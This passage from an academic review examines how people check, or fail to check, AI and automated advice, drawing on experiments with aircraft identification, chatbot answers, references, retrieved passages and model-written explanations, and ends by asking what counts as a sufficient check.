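The cadets did better, but a switched answer does not show which of the three routes led to the error. Suppose one group re-examines the aircraft on 82% of wrong-advice trials and always takes in what it sees, while another always re-examines the aircraft but takes in its features only 82% of the time. Both groups would follow 18% of the wrong advice, but encouragement to look again would help only the first. Respondents who kept a right answer may not have looked again either.

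Differences in skill further complicate the comparison. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely above chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, whether or not they check it. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. And since every chance to revise an answer came with advice, participants could not make omission errors.

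### Chatbots and their sources

Research on chatbots has much the same gap. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people who use AI systems that sometimes give plausible but false answers. They distinguish doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and classify all 18 studies as examining reliance but only six as examining verification. Researchers often vary a feature meant to encourage checking, such as a warning, and infer from people's final decisions that checking has changed.

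A few recent experiments directly record how people check automated advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension logged every web address they visited.

Some participants checked every answer and others never did. Whether they checked depended mostly on the attitudes they brought with them, such as how far they trusted chatbots, rather than on anything about the answer. Neither group directed its effort to where it would help, since checking everything wastes time on sound answers and checking nothing catches no errors. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, participants dropped the less useful readings but still checked the necessary ones. However, the chatbot participants earned £0.10 for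 each question they answered, right or wrong, so by the cost-benefit rule for checking, it was hardly worth opening another page.

Participants who consulted further AI systems were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. The researchers had chosen the false answers themselves, so another AI system was not especially likely to repeat them. In ordinary use, two systems may make the same mistake because they were trained on similar material. The result therefore does not establish that a second chatbot is the better check. For the web searches, the addresses in the log do not show whether a page contained the answer or whether the participant read that far. Less attentive processing could partly explain why searching did not help, but so could poor search results.

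Many AI systems now attach references to their answers, which should make checking easier. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems. For every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. They used ChatGPT's references most, with rates of about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above four out of five.

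The sample is tiny and the systems date from mid-2025, so the exact rates matter little. Students might also have been able to judge the answers to some questions unaided, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. But these students opened few sources even though they had been asked to evaluate accuracy, so people who only want an answer probably open fewer.

Eye tracking has not yet shown whether people check AI health advice against other information. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports longer fixations on health information written by an AI system than on text written by humans, which may mean that people read it more carefully. But the text is the advice, not the evidence for it, and a patient can read a chatbot's answer closely without comparing it with anything else.

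### Passages and explanations

If people rarely open a source, a designer can show them the evidence directly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to do this. Participants judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

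Both kinds of help saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanation accepted more wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other experiments, where sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

In terms of the tank example, the paragraphs are raw data, though only a selection. The explanation is more output from an aid, and the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer. An operator who reads it is like one who asks why the valve is thought to be blocked and gets a fluent account of blocked valves instead of the flow reading. The operator could read that account with full attention and still not have checked anything. In this case the interface, not the operator's carelessness, reduces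 the sampling.

The search picks paragraphs for their similarity to the AI's answer, so they are good for showing whether the article supports what the answer contains but less useful for showing what the answer leaves out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using retrieved passages were faster than people using full texts but missed more key information. They suggest sending people to the whole document when the answer is complicated.

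### What counts as a sufficient check

The AutoCAMS researchers could draw up a normative parameter set because the plant had nine possible faults, each with known symptoms. Nobody can do that for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The correct answer to a question may also change. The country with the most forest per person was Suriname during the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, but by the end of that November it was Guyana. A participant who checked carefully but a little later could have marked a right answer as wrong.

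Researchers can avoid the problem by planting an error. Lyell and colleagues knew which medicine was dangerous for each patient, so they knew which reference would reveal the danger. This method is enough to study why a particular error was missed, but it can't guide doctors, who don't know in advance which medicine is dangerous. It also doesn't count sensible checks of the other medicines on the list.

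Another approach is to split the advice into claims and ask what evidence would overturn each one. Checking a list of threats to an animal takes more reading than checking a study's location, which takes one sentence. A paragraph or two can confirm that each listed threat is real, but only the whole article can show that none is missing. The difference between confirming listed threats and looking for missing ones parallels the difference between commission and omission errors.

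Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations, and have treated this as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault of the tool. The minimum check is to look up each cited case, which shows whether it exists. To check that a real case supports the argument, the lawyer has to read and understand the judgment.

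How many claims to check, and how thoroughly, also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Someone doing a crossword might not need to check a chatbot's answer about a drug, while a nurse about to give an injection might need to check the same answer thoroughly. A list based only on the content of the advice would miss this difference. An organisation could set a minimum check for each use, such as requiring a nurse to find the dose in an approved reference, and researchers could then measure whether people meet it.

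Researchers would still need to know what people took in. The recall questions from AutoCAMS would need only small changes to work with text. Researchers could plant an error in a chatbot's answer, log whether participants open the passage that contradicts it, and ask some of them, before they decide, what the passage said. If a participant opened the passage but cannot report its content, eye tracking could show whether they reached the relevant line.
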